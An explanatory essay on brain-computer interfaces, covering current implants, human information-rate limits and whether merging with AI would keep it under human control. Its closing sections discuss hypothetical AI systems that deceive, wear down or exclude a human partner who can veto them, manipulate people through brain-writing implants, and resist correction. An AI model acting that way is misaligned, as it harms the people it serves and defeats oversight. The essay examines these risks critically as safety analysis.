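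Two earlier systems were faster, but both got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives their speeds as 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and 62 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. All of these interfaces are much slower than natural conversation, which runs at about 160 words per minute.

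Harrell's electrodes take about 7.7 million voltage readings a second, but he communicates through the device at about one word a second.

Neuralink is testing speech too, in a trial called VOICE that plans to enrol six people. Its second participant, Kenneth Shock, received his implant in January 2026. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) reports that he trained the decoder in three stages, first saying sentences aloud, then mouthing them, and finally imagining them without moving. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Brain Implant Helps Speech-Impaired Man Speak First Words* (2026) describes a video the company released in September, in which a man tells his partner "I love you" through an implant without speaking. These demonstrations go further than Harrell's system, which reads attempts to move the mouth. But a short video doesn't show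 how many words a minute a person can manage or how many come out wrong. Neuralink acknowledges that speed and accuracy still need work, and is aiming for 140 words per minute.

### Where other companies put their electrodes

Electrodes inserted into brain tissue can pick up individual neurons, but piercing the tissue damages it. Devices on the surface of the brain or in a blood vessel do less damage but collect a less detailed signal. Most of the differences between companies result from where they choose to place their electrodes.

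| Device | Position | Channels | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads in the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 people since 2024 |
| Paradromics Connexus | Fine electrodes in the cortex | 421 | First long-term recipient in June 2026 |
| Precision Layer 7 | Thin film on the brain's surface | 1,024 | Temporary use, for up to 30 days |
| Synchron Stentrode | Mesh tube in a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | Ten people with the first version |
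| NEO (Tsinghua University and Neuracle, China) | On the membrane covering the brain | 8 | In patients since October 2023 |
| Science Corporation PRIMA | Under the retina; writes only | 378 | 38 people in a European trial |

Paradromics is Neuralink's closest rival in method. Fromson explains in *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface* that the company's electrodes connect to a small transceiver in the chest, which sends the data out of the body wirelessly. The first long-term recipient is a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that she had used the device to choose her own words and talk with her grandchildren on the phone. Her first free sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." The company has also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech. Its founder,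 Matt Angle, describes the device as a conduit between human intention and AI.

Precision Neuroscience's implant is a film that does not pierce the brain. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience* reports that the FDA cleared the film to map brain activity for up to 30 days at a time. The clearance lets the company earn money and collect recordings while it develops a permanent interface for people with paralysis.

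Synchron implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors pass it up through the jugular vein, and it records through the wall of a blood vessel. One person has used the first version for more than five years. On 12 November 2026, the company stopped enrolling patients in its trial of the second version because of problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) says Synchron did so voluntarily and had found no danger to patients, but is also laying off staff. The article argues that better AI cannot fully make up for the limited signal available from inside a vein.

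NEO also records less detail in exchange for greater safety. It has only eight electrodes and leaves the brain's protective membrane intact. Its first user could still operate an air-powered glove and pick up a bottle, so useful control of one movement takes few channels. A high channel count doesn't guarantee the best results, since Harrell's system has a quarter as many electrodes as Neuralink's.

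### Devices that write to the senses

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which are the most successful devices for sending signals into the nervous system. A processor behind the ear divides sound into bands by pitch and sends each band to a different electrode in the inner ear. About 20 electrodes replace thousands of sensory cells. New users often describe voices as robotic or squeaky. After months of practice, many can follow speech well, even on the telephone, but music and crowded rooms remain difficult.

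Touch requires electrodes in the brain itself. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh implanted them in the area of Nathan Copeland's brain that handles touch. Copeland is paralysed from the chest down, but stimulating this area makes him feel pressure or tingling that seems to come from his own hand. He also controls a robotic arm through other electrodes. When sensors on the robot's fingers triggered these feelings, he typically took about 10 seconds to grasp and move an object, compared with about 21 seconds without them.

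An implant from the German company CorTec stimulates the brain of a man recovering from a stroke to help him move again, and also lets him control a computer. According to CorTec's chief executive, this was the first documented case of one implant doing both in one patient (Alexander, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*).

Restoring sight is harder. Science Corporation's implant replaces light-sensing cells at the back of the eye. Glasses with a camera project infrared light onto the chip, and the chip stimulates the remaining cells of the retina. In a trial with people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, 26 of the 32 tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. The implant gives them black-and-white vision with little detail, and they need the glasses to magnify text.

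People whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work would need an implant in the visual cortex. An electrical pulse there makes the person see a phosphene, a small spot of light, and several spots together can form a crude shape. In a Spanish experiment, a woman who had been blind for 16 years had 96 electrodes implanted for six months and could recognise some letters. Neuralink plans an implant of this kind called Blindsight, whose launch Musk announced in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. It would have many more electrodes than the Spanish device, but this would not necessarily produce a better picture. Neighbouring spots can merge, and spots can change position when the eyes move.

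Cochlear implants work partly because engineers know how the inner ear is laid out, with high pitches at one end and low ones at the other. The brain's touch areas also have a rough map of the skin, and its visual areas have one of the field of view. Nobody has found such a map for ideas. A device can make someone feel a tap on a finger, but knowing how to do that helps little in building one that makes someone understand a legal argument.

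### Merge Labs and the plan to avoid electrodes

Altman's company, Merge Labs, wants to connect with neurons without putting anything solid in the brain. According to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*, it plans to use molecules instead of electrodes and to carry information with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the body. Over decades, it expects to serve patients first and then ordinary consumers.

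Ultrasound alone cannot detect spikes. It can detect the increase in blood flow where neurons are active, and researchers have used this to work out which way a monkey intends to move. But blood flow changes a second or more after the neurons fire, and the skull weakens and distorts the sound. Combining ultrasound with a molecule that it could detect, and that responded directly to a neuron's activity, might give a faster and more precise signal. Doctors would have to deliver such molecules safely to a very large number of brain cells, possibly by altering the cells' genes so that they made the molecules themselves. That would be a serious medical intervention even without brain surgery.

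Merge Labs has not publicly shown a complete brain interface working in a person. So far researchers have demonstrated some of the parts, mostly in animals.

Merge Labs raised $252 million from several investors, including OpenAI, which has not disclosed its share. Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell* lists Bain Capital Ventures and Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, as other investors. Press reports have left it unclear whether OpenAI supplied all the money, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the company only as "participating in" the round, without giving an amount. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* puts the value of Merge Labs at about $850 million, a large sum for a plan at this stage.

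### Surgical risk and durability

Any operation that opens the skull can cause bleeding, infection or seizures. In January 2026 Neuralink reported no serious device-related adverse events among its 21 participants, according to NDTV Profit's *Heartfelt Breakthrough* (2026). This is encouraging, but the group is too small to rule out fairly common problems. Even if 13 per cent of patients had serious device-related problems, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in a group this size. Neuralink has submitted safety results from its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*.

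Researchers also choose trial participants carefully. According to its registry entry, *VOICE* excludes people with severe obesity, poorly controlled epilepsy or diabetes, or a moderate or high risk of serious complications from surgery. Complications could be more common if a much wider population received implants.

Implants can last for years. More than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each of Harrell's four arrays were still detecting spikes after 19 months, and the patterns associated with speech had changed little. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a woman with late-stage ALS who used a simpler implant at home for about seven years. But Harrell's device has wires that pass through the skin, which can let in infection. A caregiver needs about 20 minutes a day to set it up, and the computers fill a cart. Fully implanted devices have no wires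 through the skin, but if an implanted part fails, replacing it requires another operation. Paradromics will follow its first participant for six years.

A patient who cannot speak may reasonably accept these risks for five good years of conversation. A healthy thirty-year-old would need an implant that works for half a century, or repeated brain surgery to replace it, and would depend on the manufacturer to keep supporting it. Today's implants would let that person use a computer, but slightly less well than with a mouse and keyboard.

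### The forecasts of 2017

In 2017, Musk estimated that people without disabilities would be able to use a brain interface in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thought it might take 50 years. Musk's forecast now looks almost certain to be wrong, because Neuralink's pivotal trial is only for people with severe paralysis, and approval to sell the implant even to them is probably years away. Naam's date, around 2067, is too distant to test, though nothing since 2017 suggests he was too cautious about the surgery.

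Musk was closer to right about the first step. Neuralink had no human patients in 2017, and its participants now spend much of their day using their implants. According to Contrary Research, the company still intends to offer implants to healthy volunteers for enhancement once it has shown that the devices are safe.

No healthy person is publicly known to have received a brain implant for augmentation, though at least one has received one for research. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who had spent decades developing implants for paralysed patients, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own brain. He wanted recordings from someone who could still speak, to match the signals to the words. He temporarily lost his speech after the operation, and within months surgeons had to remove some of the hardware because the wound had not closed properly.

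## Whether a faster connection would make people think faster

In arguing for a faster connection, Musk assumes that people have far more in their minds than they can express by typing or talking. If he is right, an implant that bypassed the body would let them express more of it. But people may already type and talk about as fast as they can work out what to say. In that case, a faster connection would mainly help people who have lost the use of their bodies.

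### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Ten such answers can identify one possibility out of 1,024.

An expert typist copies English at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost five bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average, because a reader who has seen the text so far can often guess what comes next. So the typist's rate is:

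2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people also type more slowly than the expert. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which is about 4 bits per second.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the typist to introduce a survey of human performance covering most of a century. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't change the text, so they treat it as noise. They ignore the typist's yawns for the same reason.

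| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights up | about 5 |
| Playing *Tetris* at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
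| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"Ten bits per second" is therefore a rough figure, and some of the rates are several times higher. Zheng and Meister point out that the figure for speech is too high because it includes much of the redundancy they removed from the figure for typing.

The lamp experiment goes back to the psychologist W. E. Hick, who in 1952 varied the number of possible responses. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* reports that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of choices. Each doubling of the choices adds one bit, and in Hick's results it also added a fixed amount of time. People therefore gained information at a constant rate however hard the task was. Paul Fitts found a similar pattern for arm movements between targets, with a ceiling of 10 to 12 bits per second.

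These experiments all involve moving, so slow muscles might explain the results. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded is a better test because competitors look first and move afterwards. In 2023, Tommy Cherry inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold, and solved it in a little over seven seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while his hands had very little to do. If hands were the bottleneck, he should have taken far longer to solve the cube than to inspect it. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

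The senses take in information much faster than people use it. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate that people use about one bit in every 100 million that reach their senses. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person.

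Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life they could express through a faster connection. People do and think things one after another, but because they could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though all of them were happening at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

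Musk's figures for human output are close to Zheng and Meister's, though the 100 bits per second he gave in September 2026 as a person's peak is higher than anything in the survey. All three agree that people are extremely slow compared with computers, but Musk disagrees with Zheng and Meister about whether the body or the mind limits them. If the mind is the limit, his worry about being left behind is as serious as ever, but a faster connection is the wrong remedy. Zheng and Meister expect that machines will one day take over the roads and that people, being too slow, should keep off them.

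### What the measure leaves out

The survey leaves out most of what the brain does to control movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

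In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates how much information it takes to describe posture alone. He founded Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He gives each of 14 groups of joints only ten possible positions, updated ten times a second, and even this crude description of a body takes about 465 bits per second. Real movement is much finer. Describing how a hand shapes itself to grasp ordinary objects takes more than 20 separate controls, and a pianist can play over 800 notes a minute with each hand.

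Laboratory tasks may also make the brain look simpler than it is, because a monkey doesn't need complicated brain activity to push a lever in a few directions. *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* reports that the motor cortex of a flying bat produces activity with several times as many independent dimensions as earlier studies found in constrained tasks. Zheng and Meister raise the same worry about their own field.

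So 10 bits per second is roughly the speed at which people make deliberate choices, not the speed of the whole brain. The replies do less to weaken that narrower claim. Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Angle's 465 bits describe what a body can do, not what a person decides, and he concludes that the mind may be what limits the body. The distinction matters for the choice of device. Someone steering a robotic arm would benefit from all the fine control that the survey ignores, but someone who wants to ask an AI a question and understand the answer is mostly making conscious choices, for which the argument still holds.

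Angle's other objection concerns experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision takes only one bit, so the player could just say "left" or "right" to a robot, but that would take away everything that makes the game worth playing. This is a good reason to build high-bandwidth devices for people who have lost their sight or movement. It also gives some support to Musk's hope for an AI that feels like part of oneself, since feeling may require far more data than deciding. However, making experience richer would not make people think faster.

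A harder problem for Zheng and Meister is that nobody can directly measure thoughts that never lead to an action or a report. The closest they come is an estimate based on the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker chose from about a million possible things in a few seconds, which again comes to 10 bits per second or less. This estimate shows how fast people can pick one thing when asked, but not whether they had many other thoughts that they could have expressed through a faster connection.

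No one knows what causes the limit. People seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time, although the brain has more than enough neurons to run many. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would shrink if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the magazine that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but that the reason for it is unknown. Until someone finds the cause, it is too early to rule out an implant that could raise the limit. But an implant that only reads the motor cortex would pick up signals already subject to it.

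### A racing engine on bicycle tyres

A better argument for Musk's intuition starts from how much the brain computes. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ rate of communication

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, takes the brain's computing power to be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, based on an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain. He rounds human communication to 100 bits per second, so by his estimate a person performs about 10¹⁶ operations for every bit communicated. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second and could send about 10⁹ bits per second, or about ten operations per bit. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's, which can transfer very little of its power to the road.

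A faster connection would not necessarily make people think faster. The figure of 10¹⁸ measures the work of running a brain, and much of that work goes into seeing, balancing and moving, not into finished thoughts waiting to get out. Similarly, a navigation program may compare millions of routes before it displays "turn left", and a faster screen would not improve the directions. Lawrence's ratio shows that a huge amount of activity stays inside the head, but Musk's argument also requires a good part of that activity to be worth sending, which the ratio does not show.

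Lawrence himself draws a different lesson, that because people can share so little of what they think, they have to build detailed models of one another, which allow a small signal to convey a great deal. In his example, a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows what has happened. Musk treats the compression of thoughts into words mainly as a loss, but the couple in this example understand each other while communicating almost nothing directly.

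### Recording, decoding and confirming

Engineers and advocates often use "bandwidth" for quite different quantities. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, separates three of them:

1. **What a device can record.** This depends on the number of electrodes, where they are, and how precisely they measure.
2. **What software can decode.** Some of the recorded activity reveals what a person is seeing, preparing to do or feeling, and much of it reveals nothing useful.
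3. **What the person can select and confirm.** A decoded state becomes something the person has said only if he or she recognises it and is willing to stand behind it.

Each second, Harrell's millions of voltage readings are reduced to about a dozen estimated speech sounds, and then to about one word. Adding electrodes directly increases the number of readings. It usually increases the number of estimated speech sounds by less, because neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same activity, and it has no direct effect on how fast someone decides what to say.

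*High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces (2025)* describes an interface that uses electrodes on the scalp. The user looks at one of many targets on a screen, and software identifies the target from the brain's response. Going from 9 electrodes to 66, about seven times as many, raised the peak rate by 29 per cent, from about 376 to 485 bits a minute. Extra electrodes help most when the software has fine distinctions to make. With readings of 0.2 seconds, the larger set was 24 per cent faster when there were 40 targets and 80 per cent faster when there were 200.

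A slow user may still need a complex device. Angle compares an interface to a speed camera, which has to photograph a number plate in detail even though the billing department needs only a few characters. Jiang agrees that recovering a slow message from noisy brain activity may take an enormous amount of raw data. Denser implants could therefore bring people with paralysis large gains in accuracy and reliability, and in speed until users approach the pace of ordinary speech. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* shows how much room for improvement a slow interface can have. Users of Brainfingers, which needs no implant, managed less than 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

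If software can guess the rest of a sentence, the user can approve it instead of spelling it out, so each choice produces more text. But the more the software guesses, the more the user has to check. A decoder that sent out everything it could detect in the brain would be faster than speech, but much of what it sent would not be what the person had chosen to say. Several words may be active in the brain before a speaker settles on one, and people prepare remarks that they then decide not to make.

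In Ball's example, an AI uses a writer's brain activity to complete a half-formed essay in a few seconds. At the reading speeds in Zheng and Meister's survey, the writer would still need two or three minutes to find out what a 1,000-word essay said. That may be much faster than writing it, but most of the time saved comes from the AI's ability to write, which people can already use by dictating a prompt.

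Jiang concedes that existing measurements all come from people using natural bodies, so there may be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. But he argues that people don't need one to produce complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. The rest comes from practised movements, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism.

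### Why a skill is not a file

In *The Matrix* (1999), Neo has combat training loaded through a socket in his head, opens his eyes and says "I know kung fu". Musk hopes for an interface that writes to the brain, which raises the question of whether it could do anything like this.

Jiang uses the piano to explain why copying brain activity from one person to another probably couldn't transfer a skill. A pianist's skill depends on the independence of the fingers, the force of each keystroke, the sound the pianist expects to hear and the corrections they make when the actual sound is wrong. Practice tunes all of these to one pair of hands. If a device copied the pattern of activity from a concert pianist's cortex into someone else's, the pattern would be calibrated for the wrong fingers and muscles. Riding a bicycle similarly involves a loop of leaning, sensing and correcting that runs through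 the eyes, inner ear, muscles and the bicycle itself. The learner has to tune the whole loop, of which the brain is only one part.

The film avoids this objection, perhaps by accident, because Neo uses his kung fu in a simulated world with a simulated body. A program that controls both his brain and his body could make them match.

Stimulation might still help people learn faster, for instance by giving them clearer feedback about their mistakes. That would be a form of augmentation, but they would still have to practise.

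Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas to the brain. The amount of data seems manageable. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information day and night for a century, at about 10 bits per second, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which a fast internet connection can carry in under a minute. But the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and nobody knows which of them to change to teach a person a given fact. The right synapses probably differ from person to person, since new knowledge has to connect with what each person already knows. Language handles this problem well because the listener's own brain works out how to store the information.

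### The case for hundreds of millions of connections

Some advocates of augmentation accept most of these criticisms of present implants and conclude that engineers should build much more ambitious ones. A thousand electrodes may be plenty for moving a cursor or decoding speech. But to expand working memory or add computing power to a brain, a device would have to take part in thinking, exchanging signals with the brain roughly as one part of the brain does with another.

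Much of Zheng and Meister's argument doesn't apply to this proposal. Their limit concerns what a person takes in and does, but far more information moves within the brain, including about 100 million bits per second along the optic nerve alone. A device that worked as an extra piece of cortex could improve a person's decisions even if they communicated them no faster. Such a device would also be closer to what Musk means by a tertiary layer than anything Neuralink has built. It is uncertain whether the person could use so much extra thinking, since its results might still have to pass through the same limited attention.

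Like the tertiary layer, such a device would have to write to the brain as well as read from it, and do both at once. Otherwise it could not match what it wrote to the thought in progress. If it could do both, the brain and the software could learn from each other's responses, and engineers might not need to work out the brain's code in advance.

Proponents estimate that this would take a few hundred million connections. For comparison, the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million fibres. Matching that number would require about 195,000 of Neuralink's present implants.

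Today's designs can't simply be scaled up, because they would produce too much heat. If each of 200 million channels used only a millionth of a watt, together they would give off 200 watts, about ten times as much heat as the brain produces. Warming the surrounding tissue by a degree or two can be harmful. Heat already limits much smaller devices. Neuropixels Ultra, a probe for research animals, has about 6,100 recording sites but can read only 384 of them at a time.

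Transmitting the data would also be difficult. If each channel followed one neuron that fired three times a second, reporting which neuron had fired would take about 17 billion bits per second. Neuralink's implant communicates by Bluetooth, which carries a few million at most. A dense interface would probably need optical fibres through the skin, an outside power supply and a pump to circulate coolant between the skull and a radiator. Regulators seem unlikely to approve this for healthy people, and few healthy people seem likely to want it. Hundreds of millions of electrodes could also destroy some of the tissue they were meant to enhance.

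Some useful devices that read and write brain activity could be less dense. *Feasible closed-loop stimulation for neural latent dynamics control* predicts that about 100 channels, divided between recording and stimulation, could halve the error in steering brain activity along a chosen path. The prediction, which the paper calls speculative, applies to stereotyped movements. So few channels might be enough because these movements follow a few simple patterns, but there is little reason to expect the same of reasoning.

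Merge Labs' plan to use molecules and ultrasound would avoid the damage electrodes cause. But molecules spread slowly and in all directions, and it isn't clear how the company would get signals to and from the right cells at the right moment.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, a human implant would go from recording 1,000 neurons to 200 million, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings, by around 2150. Animal research has sometimes moved much faster. In 2021 scientists at Rockefeller University imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they had to use genetically altered mice and could capture each cell only about twice a second, which is too slow to follow individual spikes.

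AI may well speed up this research, and a new method could break the trend. But even if progress were ten times as fast as in the past, reaching 200 million connections would take about twelve years. In July 2026 Musk estimated that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.

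## Whether merging would keep AI under human control

Musk's control argument depends on the premise that an AI closely integrated with a person is less likely to turn against people. But a brain-computer interface might also help with AI safety in ways that don't need this premise. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), Robert Long distinguishes three possibilities: enhancement, which would make people more intelligent; merging, which would join them to AI systems; and what he calls an alignment aid, which would use brain recordings to teach AI systems how people think and what they value. An interface could be good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

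### Teaching AI with brain recordings

The alignment aid has the lowest hardware requirements because it only has to read brain activity. Long thinks existing devices worn on the head might be enough, though he isn't sure how detailed the recordings would need to be.

Developers already train AI on human judgements. A person picks the better of two answers, and training makes the AI more likely to produce answers like the one chosen. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. Long suggests also recording the person's brain activity, so that the AI can learn from how they reacted as well as from what they chose. A reader of his post pointed out that someone may find the same answer funny, slightly gross and a bit embarrassing, and that nobody can report on fifteen such scales at once. Long also suggests training AI to imitate people's brain activity along with their sentences, in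 the hope that it would produce those sentences by thinking in a more human way.

Some researchers are pursuing this. The podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* features Thorsten Zander, who co-founded a company in the field and coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that detects a user's mental state without the user trying to send anything. But a workshop group at the Foresight Institute (2023) found that the work suffered from limited access to human data and a lack of money and testable hypotheses.

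Software would first have to learn which brain activity goes with which reaction, probably by asking people. Some of the relevant regions also lie deep in the brain. Long admits that asking people to rate their reactions from one to ten might work nearly as well. Facial expressions, heart rate and pupil size are easier to record than brain activity, yet the safety researchers he spoke to in 2021 knew of no alignment work that used even those.

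More data could also make an AI harder to correct. In some proposed designs, the AI lets people correct it because it is uncertain what they want and they may know better. An AI that could predict a person almost perfectly from brain data would have less reason to defer to them. If its model of the person was subtly wrong, they might no longer be able to correct the error.

Musk's recent statements fit the alignment aid better than merging. In 2024, he compared an AI dealing with people to a person who wants to make a plant happy when the plant is "not saying a lot" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, doubts that this would be a problem. In his *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), he argues that an advanced AI trying to help would understand very well what people meant when they spoke.

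Shulman's reply seems right for very capable systems, so brain data would be most useful for training weaker ones. In either case, an AI could learn from the data what people want without coming to care about it, and could use that knowledge to exploit them, as a con artist does.

### Five objections to merging

The most thorough critique of merging as a safety plan is *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by niplav, a pseudonymous writer who acknowledges being neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher.

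niplav's first complaint is that nobody has explained what merging would involve. Urban's account of the tertiary layer describes how it would feel, but not which decisions the person would make and which the AI would make. niplav tries to fill the gap with three designs:

- **The person supplies the values.** The AI presents possible outcomes, the interface reads how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI looks for ways to reach the best.
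- **The person does some of the thinking.** People take over whichever part of the system is most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave short-term planning to the AI.
- **The person can override the AI.** The AI acts by itself until the person steps in.

So merging can be defined, but all three designs work only while the AI accepts the person's contribution, and none includes a reason why it would.

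The second objection is that merging is only faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate outcomes, write plans and press a stop button. If none of these makes an AI safe, doing them faster won't make it much safer. Serruya makes the related argument in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bandwidth can't explain why humans are more intelligent than bonobos, since both take in and send out information at about the same rate.

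The best reply is that speed sometimes matters. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns is studying whether interfaces could let people oversee AI in real time and intervene sooner. niplav accepts that someone who could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened might notice a deceptive plan. However, they would have to understand the reasoning as fast as the AI produced it, which is doubtful given the known limits on how fast people can process information.

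Third, a fixed gain doesn't last. If an interface makes supervisors twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the supervisors are back where they started. Advocates of merging can answer that a temporary gain is enough if people use it for something lasting, such as aligning the first very capable systems. This is a good answer, but it means giving up Musk's picture of a permanent partnership.

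The fourth objection is that an AI may have a motive to undermine its human partner. Suppose the AI has a goal that the partner doesn't share, and the partner can veto its plans. Each veto makes the goal harder to reach, so the AI has a reason to deceive the partner, wear them down or exclude them. niplav assumes the AI is a maximiser, meaning that it always takes whatever action best achieves its goal, but real systems may not be like that. An AI that settled for good enough results, or reliably followed rules, would have less reason to get rid of its partner. But it would also have less reason to turn on people if it were separate from them, so merging would not be what made it safer.

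Finally, an interface that writes to the brain would give the AI a new way to manipulate the person. niplav points out that people have had a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, because their ancestors lived among other people who tried it. Neurons have had no comparable preparation for hostile stimulation. Fortune (2022) observed that superintelligent machines could use Musk's two-way implants to control people as easily as people could use them to remain dominant.

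Engineers could build an interface that only reads, or use hardware to limit where and how strongly it stimulates the brain. A read-only device would remove this danger almost entirely, but it could not provide a tertiary layer, which must also write to the brain. niplav doubts that confining an AI to a few brain regions would contain its influence, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into separate modules. Tighter restrictions would also make the connection less useful.

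These last two objections leave the control argument with a dilemma, because people should give an AI access to their brains only if they can trust it, and if they can trust it, they don't need to merge with it to be safe from it. A reader of niplav's essay quotes Shulman as saying that creating aligned AI through an interface "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous".

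### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk would answer the dilemma by saying that the AI becomes trustworthy by becoming part of the person, as the cortex and the limbic system are. He extended this analogy on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, saying that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to make it happy. His example was the enormous amount of thought people put into finding sex. An AI might serve the whole person in the same way, with humans as its "source of will".

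In the brain, a more intelligent part serves a less intelligent one, which is a real example of the relationship that anyone hoping to control superintelligence needs. But niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because the two parts aren't a smarter optimiser and a weaker one with different goals.

The evolutionary history of the cortex and the limbic system supports niplav's argument. The two evolved together in the same bodies, and for hundreds of millions of years, animals whose brain parts worked badly together tended to leave fewer offspring. Neither part can survive without the other or copy itself to another body. An AI in a data centre has no such history with its user's brain. It could keep running after the user died, and the company that trained it could connect it to someone else.

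Strad, a newcomer to AI safety writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if an AI were part of people, its motives would be intrinsically tied to theirs. But being part of something doesn't guarantee this, since a tumour is part of the body and grows at its expense.

The cortex sometimes overrides the limbic system. In the same podcast, Musk described his rule that engineers should delete more parts than feels comfortable as "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". People also diet, use contraception and take drugs that dull fear. If an AI treated its owner's wishes the way the cortex treats limbic impulses, it would sometimes overrule them for its own reasons.

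Making the limbic system happy is also a poor goal for an AI that can write to the brain. The easiest way to achieve it might be to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, as *Life*'s 1960 account of the cyborg proposed for bored astronauts. The person would feel content but have no control over anything.

### Bostrom's doubts about enhancement

Enhancement avoids some of these problems, because a more intelligent person doesn't have to trust an AI. But making people intelligent enough is difficult. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says he thinks brain-computer interfaces are an unlikely route to superintelligence.

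Bostrom's first doubt is medical. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Patients may accept this for relief from severe symptoms, but healthy people would want a very large benefit before having surgery. Bostrom thinks they could get most of the benefits of an implant by using computers and the internet in the ordinary way.

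His second doubt, which would remain even if surgery were perfectly safe, is that sending the brain more data would do little good. The eyes already send it millions of bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in making sense of them. To benefit from more data, engineers would also have to upgrade the parts that interpret it, which make up nearly the whole brain. The resulting prosthesis would be a human-level AI, and anyone who could build one would not need to implant it.

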